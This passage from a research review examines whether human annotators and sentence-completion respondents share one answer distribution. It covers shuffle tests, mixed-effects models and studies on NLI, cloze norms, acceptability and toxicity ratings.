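Given one annotation, the program identified the right annotator 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of fifty annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Averaging largely cancels out the topics of the fifty items and preserves any habit that recurs in all of them. But most of the habit may lie in the explanations, so four people could choose their labels from identical distributions and still be easy to recognise by their prose.

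### Shuffling the names within each item

If all annotators share one distribution, chance alone determines which of them gave which answer to an item. A researcher can therefore keep each item's answers fixed, randomly reassign the annotators' names among them, and recalculate any statistic that depends on who gave which answer. Repeating this a few thousand times shows the range of values the statistic takes when answers are unrelated to who gave them. A value from the original data far outside that range is evidence against the assumption.

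Suppose Ann and Ben disagree on ten NLI items, with Ann choosing "neutral" and Ben choosing "entailment" each time. Randomly keeping or swapping their names on each item gives 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and one person has all ten "neutral" labels in only 2 of them. The items can differ from one another in any way, because answers never move between items. This is the main advantage over comparing people's overall averages, which can mislead if some people got harder items.

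Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 shuffles on the VariErr explanations. They measured twenty features of the writing, including length, quotation marks and the use of words such as "might", and calculated how much of the variance in each feature was associated with the annotator's identity. The average was 3.9% in the real data and 0.6% after shuffling, a difference that chance would produce about once in 5,000 tries. In a second dataset, where four annotators scored how nearly two questions were paraphrases, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%. These results show that annotators have stable writing habits, but the test did not cover their choice of labels. The four VariErr annotators used the labels at different rates, with one choosing "neutral" most often and "entailment" least often. Applying the same shuffle to the labels would show whether chance could explain that.

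For tasks with a correct answer, the statistic can be accuracy. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, examined seven public datasets, each with 17 to 722 workers making yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a photograph showed a certain kind of bird. They found evidence in all seven that workers differed in accuracy, and they recommend testing for such differences in each new domain.

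They also warn that a statistically significant difference can be trivial. To test whether tasks with the same correct answer were equally hard, they compared the success rates on the apparently easier and apparently harder halves. In one dataset the gap was 0.338, larger than in any of 999 shuffles. But the typical shuffle gave 0.292, so the real differences in difficulty may have been too small to matter. With enough data, a shuffle test will also detect trivial differences between people, so a researcher needs to measure the size of the differences too.

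### Separating people from items

Mixed-effects models provide such a measure. For a yes-or-no answer, a suitable model is

log-odds of "yes" = α + v_j + u_i + z_ij,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The constant α sets the average, v_j raises or lowers it for item j, and u_i does so for person i on every item. The last term, z_ij, is the person-by-item interaction, which covers someone who reads one particular sentence in her own way. The researcher estimates how widely each of the three terms varies. Under the shared-distribution assumption, v_j may vary as much as it likes, but u_i and z_ij must not vary at all.

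The interaction between person and item is the hardest part to estimate. If each person answers each item only once, it is unclear whether an unusual answer comes from a stable personal reading or from chance. Estimating the full model therefore requires many people to answer many items more than once.

In an April 2026 paper, Chew and colleagues use this kind of model to explain labelling. In one version, each item has a single true label, and an annotator misses it because the item is difficult, because she has a stable tendency to err, or because she is tired or distracted. In the other version, each annotator has her own true label for an item, which combines an interpretation everyone shares with her lasting personal deviation from it. The same three causes still produce errors, but an error is now a departure from the annotator's own true label.

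They applied both versions to VariErr, which is unusually informative because it has a second round. Two months after labelling, the same four annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, without knowing who had written them, and judged whether each made sense. Chew and colleagues fitted three models, and the table gives the standard deviation of each component in log-odds.

| What the model predicts | Items | Labellers | Other components |
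|---|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 between two ways of coding an error |
| The labeller later rejects her own label and explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 | none |
| A judge accepts a label and explanation | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1.08 between judges, 0.48 between labeller-judge pairs |

When Chew and colleagues measured errors against a consensus, errors varied more between items than between labellers. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, but this is partly circular, because an item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had between them accepted more than one label for it. When errors were measured against each labeller's own later judgement, they varied greatly between labellers and hardly at all between items, and people were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. From this contrast, and from the variation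 between judges and between pairs, Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than one shared truth.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The second model compares each person only with herself, so it can't detect whether two people read an item differently. It measures how often people reject their own earlier annotations. A labeller one standard deviation above the average would reject about 21% of hers, and one the same distance below would reject about 2%. A labeller might reject more because she had labelled carelessly or had become stricter, and neither would mean that the correct labels were different for her.

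The third model comes closer to the question, because in it people judge each other's labels. Chew and colleagues predicted that under one shared truth, the variance between items would be much larger than any other. Under individual truths, they expected the variances between labellers and between labeller-judge pairs to be much larger than the variance between items. The variances were 0.94 for items, 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for labeller-judge pairs and 1.16 for judges. By these criteria, individual truths fail as clearly as a single truth does. The variance between judges was larger than that between items, and the variances between labellers and between pairs were smaller.

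In their discussion, they treat the variation between judges as evidence for individual truths. This variation does show that the four judges were not interchangeable. On an average item, a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept about 97% of the annotations, and one who was one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76%. But strictness about other people's explanations differs from a preference for particular labels, since a strict judge and a lenient one could still agree on the best label for every item.

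The variation between pairs is the best sign of shared ways of reading, since some people accept each other's labels more often than their general habits would predict. But in four of the sixteen pairs, an annotator is judging her own labels, and the model has no separate term for this. If the odds of acceptance were about three times as high for one's own labels as for other people's, that alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.48, even if no two annotators understood each other especially well. Refitting the model without those four pairs would show whether they account for the variation.

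The sample of people is also small, because only four judges made the 7,710 judgements used in the third model. Even if we knew the strictness of all four exactly, and strictness followed a normal distribution in the wider population, a 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 4.0. The data are good evidence that these four people differ, but they don't allow a precise estimate of how much annotators differ in general.

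VariErr also lacks the repeated labels needed to distinguish a stable personal reading from a momentary lapse. The two "trials" in the first model are two ways of scoring a single annotation. In one, an error is any label that differs from the consensus, and in the other it also depends on whether the explanation made sense. The variation between the trials comes from the scoring rules, so we can learn little from it about whether people would change their labels on another day.

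Chew and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, noting that few annotators and few repeats make the components hard to separate, and that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training. They describe their diagnostic as "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation. A more cautious reading of their results is that differences between items in VariErr matter about as much as differences between the people judging them. Even on that reading, the results are enough to reject the assumption that those four people's judgements of explanations come from one shared distribution.

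### Why researchers rarely run these tests

In 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistently individual annotators answered when a question was repeated. More than half concerned machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the delay before the repeat, and most of the others had repeated the question within the same session, when people could easily remember their answers. Most of the papers that gave a reason for the measurement cited checking the quality of the annotators' work, and none suggested that a person's inconsistency might be informative in itself.

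Cost is probably one reason researchers rarely collect a second answer from the same person, since the same money could buy a label for a new item. People also drop out. Of the thirty workers who began the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, sixteen finished both rounds of all four tasks. On crowdsourcing platforms, each worker typically labels only a small part of a dataset, so any two workers may have few items in common.

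For next words, the main obstacle is that the published Provo norms don't identify which participant gave each answer. If they did, researchers could run most of the tests in this section. They could correlate one person's answers across passages, shuffle participant labels within each context, and estimate how much people differ overall. They still couldn't measure self-agreement or the full person-by-item interaction, because nobody answered the same context twice. Luke and Christianson did include a participant number in the other half of the corpus, which records the eye movements of 84 readers. If the original survey responses survive, adding an anonymous participant number to each would allow a direct test of the assumption on the answers that researchers now use to train and evaluate language models.

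## Do speakers differ in the words they produce?

People may give different next words because they all have much the same candidates in mind and chance decides which one each person says, or because each person has a settled expectation and those expectations differ. Psychologists have held versions of both views. Lopukhina, Lopukhin and Laurinavichyute (2021), in *Morphosyntactic but not lexical corpus-based probabilities can substitute for cloze probabilities*, write that research with the next-word task usually assumes people fill the gap by sampling from a subjective distribution, the same one that guides their predictions when they read. Nakamura (2023), in *Generating and Measuring Predictions in Language Processing*, contrasts this with the view that only one word comes to a person's mind at a time. On that view, if 40% of people finish "The cop arrested the" with "thief", this may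 be because "thief" is the best continuation for those people and the rest do not consider it at all.

These are the extremes of a range, like worlds A and B in the breakfast example. Between them, a person can favour "thief" more than her neighbour does and still sometimes say "suspect".

### A race between words

Response times can give evidence about how a person produces a single answer. Staub, Grant and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of cloze probability and item constraint on cloze task response time*, showed people the start of a sentence, asked them to say a continuation aloud and timed how long they took to begin. People produced common answers faster than rare ones. Among answers of equal probability, they were faster when the context strongly favoured one word.

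Staub and colleagues explain both patterns as a race between words. Several words gain activation at once, at speeds that differ between words and vary from trial to trial. The person says the first word to reach a threshold. In Nakamura's illustration, "thief" might take 400 milliseconds, "suspect" 800 and "smuggler" 1,200, so the person says "thief". On another trial the times might be 700, 600 and 1,000, so the person says "suspect". A word that is usually fast wins often and early, which is why common answers come sooner. A word with a strong rival can win only when it happens to be quick, so answers come sooner in contexts with a clear favourite.

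Nakamura argues that the rival views explain these response times poorly. If people drew words from a table of probabilities, there would be no obvious reason for rare words to take longer. And if the few people who say "smuggler" firmly expected that word, they should say it as quickly as others say "thief".

The times are much less informative about whether people differ. Suppose that person i needs the time

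T_iw = m_w + d_iw + e_iw

to get word w ready, where m_w is the average for that word, d_iw is a lasting peculiarity of that person, and e_iw is momentary noise. If every d_iw is zero, everyone shares one distribution. If every e_iw is zero, each person always gives the same answer. Here is a small race with four equally likely combinations of times, in milliseconds.

| "Thief" ready after | "Smuggler" ready after | Answer | Response time |
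|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | thief | 400 |
| 400 | 1,000 | thief | 400 |
| 800 | 600 | smuggler | 600 |
| 800 | 1,000 | thief | 800 |

"Thief" wins 75% of the time, taking 533 milliseconds on average, and "smuggler" wins the other 25%, taking 600 milliseconds on average. So the rarer answer is slower, as in the real data. But the table doesn't specify whether each person draws a new row on every trial or always keeps the same one. If people draw new rows, each has a 25% chance of saying "smuggler" on any trial, whereas if they keep their rows, a quarter of them always say it. One timed answer from each person has the same distribution in both populations, and Nakamura reports that Staub and colleagues collected one answer per context from each of forty people.

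The response times are therefore evidence against the idea that everyone produces their own word equally quickly, and they suggest that several words compete in each person's mind. A researcher could find out whether each person would give the same word next time only by asking the same people again.

The simple race also fits the response times only roughly. In the human data, a straight line fitted to the response times falls by about 547 milliseconds as a word's probability rises from 0 to 1. Nakamura simulated 10,000 contexts with ten competing words each. When the finishing times had a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the fall was only 83 milliseconds. A standard deviation of 500 milliseconds increased the fall to 521, but then the response times for a single word varied more than people's do. Nakamura's solution is to let strongly activated words inhibit their competitors, which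 delays the winners of close races. Lasting differences between people would not easily solve the problem instead, because in the simple race they would add to a spread that is already too large.

Nair, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for the contribution of semantic factors to speeded cloze production times*, also found signs that the words don't race independently. They reanalysed the same data after grouping the answers by meaning. For "The internet review trashed the", for example, "book" and "movie" formed one group and "artist", "author" and "celebrity" formed another. People answered faster when their word belonged to a popular group, but slightly slower when other participants had given a different word from the same group. The slowdown is only a hint that people have candidates in common. Other participants' answers helped to predict how long each person hesitated, but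 a sentence that attracts several related answers may be harder to finish for other reasons.

### Recruiters, job-seekers and students

If people learn what to expect from the language they encounter, those who read different things should finish sentences differently. *Predictive language processing revealing usage-based variation* (Verhagen, Mos and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 122 native speakers of Dutch: 40 people who worked in recruitment, 40 job-seekers who read at least three to five job advertisements a week, and 42 students who read less than one a week. All had completed higher education or were still in it.

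All participants saw the same 70 phrases, each missing its last word. Half were typical of job advertisements, such as "goede contactuele …" ("good communication …"), which usually ends in "eigenschappen" ("skills"). The other half were typical of news reports. Participants had five seconds per phrase to name every suitable ending they could, and they named just over one on average. Verhagen and colleagues scored each answer by how often it followed the phrase in a large collection of job advertisements or news texts. For example, "40 uur per" ("40 hours per") was always followed by "week" in the advertisements, so "week" scored 100 points and any other word scored 0.

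| Group | People | Average score, job phrases | Average score, news phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 40 | 42.0 | 31.1 |
| Job-seekers | 40 | 34.3 | 32.5 |
| Students | 42 | 5.5 | 29.5 |

On the job phrases, the share of answers that matched the advertisements differed significantly between all three groups. There were no significant differences on the news phrases, so it is unlikely that recruiters are simply better at finishing phrases. Age is also unlikely to explain the gap between recruiters and job-seekers, whose average ages were 36 and 34, though the students were much younger. It is therefore implausible that everyone draws from one distribution for these job phrases. The news scores are weaker evidence that people share a distribution for the news phrases, because two groups can earn the same score with different words.

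People's average scores also varied within each group, with standard deviations between 5.5 and 10.9 points, but much of this variation may be chance. If a person's score on a single phrase typically varied by 35 points between attempts, their average over 35 phrases would vary by about 6 points.

A second task tested whether people's own answers predict how soon they start reading a word aloud. After a questionnaire and some arithmetic, participants saw each phrase again without its last word. A word chosen by the researchers then appeared, and participants read it aloud as quickly as they could. They started to speak about 55 milliseconds sooner if they had named that word themselves (99% confidence interval 46 to 65). This is roughly a tenth of the groups' average times, which were between 476 and 541 milliseconds. The estimate accounts for the word's length, its general frequency and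 the percentage of all participants who had named it. Word probabilities from a statistical model trained on general web text did not improve the predictions.

This is close to the test that compares one person's answers to two contexts, with reading speed as the second answer. If everyone shared one distribution and approached each task afresh, knowing which word a person named would not help predict her own expectations beyond what the group's percentages already show. Here it did help, but there are two complications.

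One complication is that participants had said the word aloud five to fifteen minutes before they read it, which may itself have made it easier to read. Verhagen and colleagues doubt this, because researchers usually treat such priming as short-lived. A gap of several weeks between the tasks would be more convincing. The other complication is that they calculated the percentages from all three groups together. Someone who names a typical recruiting word is more likely to be a recruiter, so her answer partly reveals her group. The 55 milliseconds are therefore better evidence that people differ than that recruiters differ from one another. Using each group's own percentages would help to separate differences within groups from differences between them.

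Verhagen and colleagues describe a similar result from Caldwell-Harris and colleagues, who flashed phrases on a screen one word at a time and asked people to report them. Orthodox Jews identified religious phrases more accurately than secular Jews did, but the two groups did equally well on other phrases.

### A bias that everyone may share

People's answers can also differ from ordinary usage even when people don't differ from one another. Smith and Levy gave 134 students at the University of California, San Diego, 300 four-word sentence beginnings and compared their answers with a trillion words of web text. For "After a cup of", 61% of the students wrote "tea" and 28% wrote "coffee", while the shares on the web were 39.1% and 39.6%. "He played a key" was followed by "role" 94% of the time on the web, but only 42% of the students wrote it. Over all the beginnings, the two sets of probabilities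 had a moderate correlation of 0.52 on a logarithmic scale. When the students' answers were compared with a collection of books instead, the correlation was 0.59.

The students favoured familiar and concrete words, and words that other words in the sentence bring to mind, which helps to explain the gap. After "In the winter and", 19% of them wrote "fall", whereas "fall" follows that phrase only 2.3% of the time on the web. This is perhaps because "winter" makes people think of "fall", even though writers normally put the two in the opposite order. Lopukhina and colleagues repeat an example from Staub and colleagues about a racing driver who wants to know how fast his engine is revving. Many people would accept that he checked his "tachometer", but few would come up with the word.

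The students' answers were also spread more evenly across words than word use in the corpus. Smith and Levy estimated that, among words with the same properties, the chance of an answer was proportional to its corpus probability raised to the power 0.79. If two such words appeared on the web in a ratio of 90 to 10, the students would give them in a ratio of about 85 to 15.

Smith and Levy suggest that people may be less certain about upcoming words than a perfectly rational reader would be. But an 85-to-15 split in the answers would also appear if 85 of 100 students were certain of one word and the other 15 were certain of another. Because the students worked through the same 300 beginnings, the original answers would allow a test of this if the records still show who wrote each one.

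Comparing pooled answers with a corpus does not show whether people differ from one another. If the task makes every student twice as inclined to write "tea" as the web would suggest, the pooled distribution is biased although the students are all alike. If some students always write "tea" and the others always write "coffee", the pooled distribution could still match the web perfectly. Smith and Levy point out that even if people answer by sampling from their expectations, the shares of answers equal those expectations only if one ignores the differences between people, "as is conventional".

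A second experiment suggested that at least some of the preference for words like "tea" reflects what readers expect, not just how people answer. Another 38 students read sentences that continued with words from the first experiment. A word's share of the answers helped to predict reading times even after Smith and Levy allowed for its corpus probability, but corpus probability added nothing once they allowed for the share of answers.

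People can also differ in their habits of answering. In their review *Prediction in reading*, Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024) note that poor motivation or a failure to follow instructions may lead some participants to give very simple answers and others to give elaborate or unnatural ones. Such a habit would recur across contexts, so it would look like annotator heterogeneity in the tests described earlier. It is heterogeneity for a researcher who wants a model to reproduce the answers, but an unwanted effect of the task for one who wants to know what people expect when they read.

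### Individuals and speech communities

Linguists have debated for decades whether each member of a community varies their speech in the same way as the community as a whole. In *Empirical Foundations for a Theory of Language Change* (1968), Weinreich, Labov and Herzog argued that variation is an orderly property of a speech community, and that knowing a language includes knowing how to vary one's speech. For example, English speakers sometimes drop the final "t" of "west", and how often they do so depends in regular ways on the neighbouring sounds and on who is speaking.

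As a group, speakers drop final "t" and "d" more often before a consonant, as in "west side", than before a vowel, as in "west end". A community could show this pattern even if no individual did, and Guy (1980) checked this in recorded speech in *Variation in the Group and the Individual*. Individuals generally followed the same ordering, and the apparent exceptions were mostly speakers with few recorded examples. Dialects still differed before a pause, where New Yorkers dropped the sounds often and Philadelphians rarely did.

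Sociolinguists can answer this question because one interview may contain hundreds of places where a speaker could drop a "t". A next-word dataset with one answer per person and context lacks this repetition. Even so, Guy's result only partly supports the shared-distribution assumption. In the mixed-effects model from the previous section, the assumption requires both the person-by-item interactions, z_ij, and the differences in people's overall rates, u_i, to be zero. People who respond to their surroundings in the same way have small z_ij, but their u_i can still differ. For example, someone who drops 60% of her final "t"s and someone who drops 20% may both drop more of them before consonants.

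Dąbrowska (2012), in *Different Speakers, Different Grammars*, argued that native speakers of a language do not all end up with the same grammar. Part of her evidence comes from work with Street on English passives and on quantifiers such as "every", in which adults with less schooling made more errors in matching sentences to pictures. These experiments tested understanding, so they don't show directly that people would choose different next words. But the dispute about grammar matters less for the next-word task, because the task lets people choose any vocabulary and, as Verhagen and colleagues remark, few linguists would deny that people differ in vocabulary.

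### One word, several concepts

People may also mean different things by the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people about either common animals or American politicians. Each participant was given one target, such as "finch", and judged which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. Each participant judged all 36 pairs twice.

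People gave the same answer both times on 88% of the pairs. Marti and colleagues put the agreement between two different people at 50% on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. These figures can't both be simple rates of agreement. If a proportion p of people choose one of two options, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The 33% must therefore measure something else, so the 38-point gap between 88% and 50% isn't comparable with the 7.5 points that Abercrombie and colleagues found for labels.

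The main evidence comes from a clustering model. The model sorts people into groups that give similar answers, starts with a preference for few groups, and assumes that a person's own answers are 88% consistent. It thus adds a group only when the disagreements are too large to blame on inconsistency. Some rare groups will be missing from any sample, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. In its basic form, the estimate is

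S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If a large sample contained eight groups, four of them with one member and two with two members, the estimate would be about twelve. With a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population.

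The estimated number of groups depends on the consistency assumed in the model. Participants judged each pair twice in one session, so memory may have raised the 88% consistency rate, and assuming too much consistency produces too many groups. Participants also tended to underestimate the variety around them, guessing too high when asked how many people out of 100 would agree with an answer.

These findings bear on next words only indirectly. Two people who picture different birds may both finish a sentence with "finch", so the differences between their concepts may not show in their answers. It is also hard to tell whether people disagree because their concepts differ or because they share the same uncertainty. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate these causes using cartoon faces that some participants had adjusted to look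 happy, sad or ambiguous. Other participants disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces looked positive or negative. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that people differ in their concept of happiness. The design did not require anyone to rate the same face twice, so some of that variation may be within each person.

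### Forty students from one university

Researchers have often collected next-word data from students. *Completion norms for 329 sentence contexts* (Bloom and Fischler, 1980) used answers from undergraduates, and Smith and Levy's study and the Provo Corpus each used participants from a single campus. Students at one university tend to be close in age and schooling, and many have read similar things.

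Whether this matters depends on the text. Verhagen and colleagues' students did about as well as the recruiters on news phrases, and news makes up part of the Provo passages. On job phrases, an average of 19% of students had named the word that the researchers later asked them to read, compared with 44% of recruiters. For a word with these rates, an estimate from forty students would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Using 4,000 students would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points, but the estimate would still be about 25 points too low for recruiters.

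The students who gave the Provo answers vary less in age, schooling and work than English speakers in general. If researchers recovered the participant numbers and found lasting differences among these students, they could reasonably expect differences at least as large in the wider population. If they found none, the shared-distribution assumption might still fail for everyone else.

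## Do annotators differ in how they judge language?

Annotators choose from a short list of labels, whereas people completing a sentence can write any word. Annotators still disagree, for at least three reasons. The text may have one right answer that some people miss by mistake, which is noise. The text may be ambiguous, so that every reader wavers between the same interpretations. Or there may be groups of people who consistently judge such texts differently. Only this last kind of disagreement conflicts with the assumption that everyone's answers come from one distribution, provided that everyone is equally prone to mistakes.

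| Cause | Answers to one item | The same person, asked again | The same person on similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around one answer | One answer dominates | Usually gives the dominant answer | Slips on different items are unrelated |
| Shared ambiguity | Several answers are common | Often switches | Sides with different people each time |
| Stable camps | Several answers are common | Usually repeats her answer | Sides with the same people again |

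Answers to a single item can therefore look the same whether all annotators find it ambiguous or stable groups of annotators judge it differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, divides the causes into those in the text, the task and the annotators, and notes that they can interact. For example, two groups of readers may agree about every clear phrase but interpret an ambiguous one differently.

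### One peak or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement in NLI looks like noise around one answer. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 online raters. Raters moved a slider from −50, if the first sentence made the second definitely false, to 50, if it made the second definitely true. After excluding unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Because some people use the ends of a slider more than others, they rescaled the answers within each batch so that every rater had the same mean and spread.

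If each pair has one true answer and people miss it by random amounts, its ratings should form a single bell curve. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture of any number of bell curves. They then compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings.

One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the mixture included a second curve that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and a third was rarely necessary. Mixtures with extra curves hardly ever predicted the held-back ratings worse than a single curve, so the extra peaks were not just accidents of the sample. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out that random error should spread the ratings more widely without creating separate peaks,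 so inattention alone is unlikely to explain the second peaks.

The 20% figure is only a rough guide to how often people take different sides. It could be too high, because two bell curves can fit a single lopsided hump better than one curve can, and ratings that cluster near the end of a slider often form such a hump. It could also miss lasting differences between people, because their ratings can form one broad peak if their leanings vary gradually instead of falling into two groups.

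People might also disagree because a sentence without context leaves them to imagine different situations. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by showing raters new items with a single word, a sentence or a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The advantage of the mixture over a single curve also rose from words to sentences but stayed about the same for paragraphs, so the extra disagreement over paragraphs could be random error from a more tiring task. There was no sign that context reduced disagreement.

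### Whether the same people form the camps

Suppose 100 people judge two sentence pairs, and they split evenly between "true" and "false" on each pair. At least three different populations would produce these results.

| Population | Same answer when asked again | Same answer to both pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between two readings | 50% | 50% |
| Each person has a settled reading of each pair, unrelated from pair to pair | 100% | 50% |
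| Two camps, one always answering "true" and the other always "false" | 100% | 100% |

Each pair has two equal peaks in all three populations. In the middle row, people differ but don't form camps. Two people who disagree about "swat" are no more likely than any other two to disagree about "confess". The mixed-effects model represents these differences with the person-by-item interaction, z_ij.

A single annotator's NLI rating might fall in one peak today and another next month, so each peak may not represent a type of person. Zhang (2021), in *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding*, built a set of models called "Artificial Annotators" to reproduce these peaks, which can be a good way to predict which items will divide people.

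Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied disagreement between raters and deliberately set aside each rater's own uncertainty, so their design doesn't show which of these populations is closest to the real one. But raters worked through batches of 20 pairs, so their answers could show whether people whose answers fell in the same peak on one pair also tended to fall in the same peak on the others.

### Habits that follow a person from item to item

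Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, looked for such habits in two larger NLI datasets. Both datasets have ten answers per sentence pair and identify who gave each answer. In one, 507 annotators chose one of three labels on questions such as whether "someone knew that something happened" implies that it happened. In the other, 1,108 annotators used a slider to judge, for example, whether someone who "didn't think that something happened" thought that it didn't happen.

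Gantt and colleagues compared three models. The standard model treated all annotators alike. The second gave each annotator a fixed bias towards some answers, like the term u_i in the mixed-effects model. The third and most flexible gave each annotator a separate version of the model's final layers, so it could represent differences in how annotators interpret certain kinds of sentence.

They scored the models on a scale where 0 means doing no better than giving the same answer to everything, and 1 is the best a model can do without knowing who is answering. In the three-label task, a model scores 1 by predicting the majority label for each pair.

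| Model | Labels, familiar annotators | Slider, familiar annotators | Labels, new annotators | Slider, new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the annotator | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Adds a constant leaning | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Adds individual interpretation | 1.17 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The scores above 1 are strong evidence against the shared-distribution assumption, because a model can score above 1 only if a person's earlier answers help predict their later ones. The model with constant leanings still scored 1.13 and 1.53 on sentences whose main verbs were not in its training data, so people carried their leanings over to new material. The advantage disappeared for new annotators, because the model had no data on their leanings.

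Models that let each annotator interpret sentences differently did not reliably outperform models that gave each annotator only a constant leaning toward certain answers. Gantt and colleagues conclude that the differences between annotators are probably shallow. People may understand a sentence pair in the same way but differ in how readily they choose "neutral" or how far they push the slider. Chew and colleagues found similar variation in strictness among the VariErr judges.

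The evidence that people interpret the sentences alike is weaker than the evidence that they lean towards different answers. Each annotator's version of the final layers has nearly 100,000 parameters, but the average annotator gave fewer than 80 answers. The model pulled each version towards the average one, but it still had little data from which to learn how an individual interprets sentences. Gantt and colleagues also note that the underlying language model may not represent the features on which people's interpretations differ.

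Whether a shallow difference matters depends on the researcher's purpose. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to compare interpretations, so they had good reason to remove differences in slider use before their analysis. A researcher who wants a model to reproduce people's answers would have to keep those differences.

### Graded people or yes/no people

Linguists have long debated whether grammaticality is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Average ratings of how acceptable sentences are form a smooth range, but they could do so even if each person made yes-or-no judgements and people disagreed with each other, as in world B.

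In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) tried to find out which is right. They machine-translated 600 English sentences into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and back again, which damaged them to different degrees. Online annotators then rated a sample of 2,500 originals and translations for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 4. One sentence averaged 3.69 in the original, 2.40 after translation through Norwegian and 1.18 after translation through Japanese. An average of 2.40 could mean that everyone hesitated between 2 and 3, or that 47% of people chose 4 and the rest chose 1.

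Average ratings were nearly the same whether annotators had two options, four options or a slider, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Lau and colleagues therefore looked at individual ratings and found that people often placed the slider somewhere in the middle. But they may do this just because the slider allows it. In earlier research, people rated some even numbers as "more even" than others, although evenness has no degrees.

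For comparison, Lau and colleagues asked people to rate numbers from odd to even and drawings of bodies from thin to fat on the same kind of slider. Few people used the middle of the slider for numbers, but many did for bodies, and the sentence ratings looked more like the body ratings. In *Measuring Gradience in Speakers' Grammaticality Judgements*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2014) had found the same contrast using photographs of men and women instead of numbers.

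These results make it unlikely that the smooth averages come only from disagreement among people who each make yes-or-no judgements. But two people can both make graded judgements and still rate the same sentence very differently, so the results don't show that people are alike. Someone may also give a middle rating because they are unsure about a yes-or-no matter. Lau and colleagues accept that graded acceptability does not prove that grammar is graded.

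The way they excluded annotators would also have hidden some of the differences between people. They rejected anyone who too often gave low ratings to the original English sentences or whose average rating was too high. These rules exclude people who click carelessly, but also unusually strict and unusually lenient judges. Only 43% of annotators passed in the slider task.

### Offensiveness and group membership

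People probably differ more about whether a comment is offensive, because the answer depends on their values and experience as well as on what the words mean. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found frequent disagreement across four datasets in which people rated online messages on four- or five-point scales. Raters were unanimous on 36% of messages when they judged violence, 11% for acceptability, 2% for hate speech and 0.5% for offensiveness.

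But a lack of unanimity is poor evidence that people differ. The offensiveness dataset had about 32 raters per message, and the others had about six. If every rater had the same 90% chance of choosing the usual rating, six raters would all choose it 53% of the time, but 32 raters would do so only 3% of the time.

Differences between groups of raters, like the one between older and younger people in the breakfast example, are better evidence. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites a study by Sap and colleagues in which conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites Goyal and colleagues, who found that LGBTQ people and some other groups tended to give higher toxicity ratings to content attacking their own group. It also cites Biester and colleagues, who found no significant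 differences between annotators of different genders on four tasks. Group differences seem clearest when the text is about the group in question.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues then tested whether group membership helps to predict an individual's ratings. They used 111,780 ratings that 5,002 people gave for the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Their baseline model learned each annotator's behaviour from that person's own ratings. They extended this model with parts shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

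The real groups did not significantly improve on the baseline or the random groups. For women, for example, the accuracy score (macro F1, which weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally) was 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

In a later study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment of texts, and the safety of conversations between people and chatbots. The model received either the text alone or the text with the person's age, gender, race and education, with an arbitrary number identifying the person, or with both.

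When the model had been given other ratings by the same annotators, demographic details improved its predictions a little, and each annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using demographic details as well as the number made no substantial difference. When the model had been given no other ratings by the annotators, demographic details barely helped.

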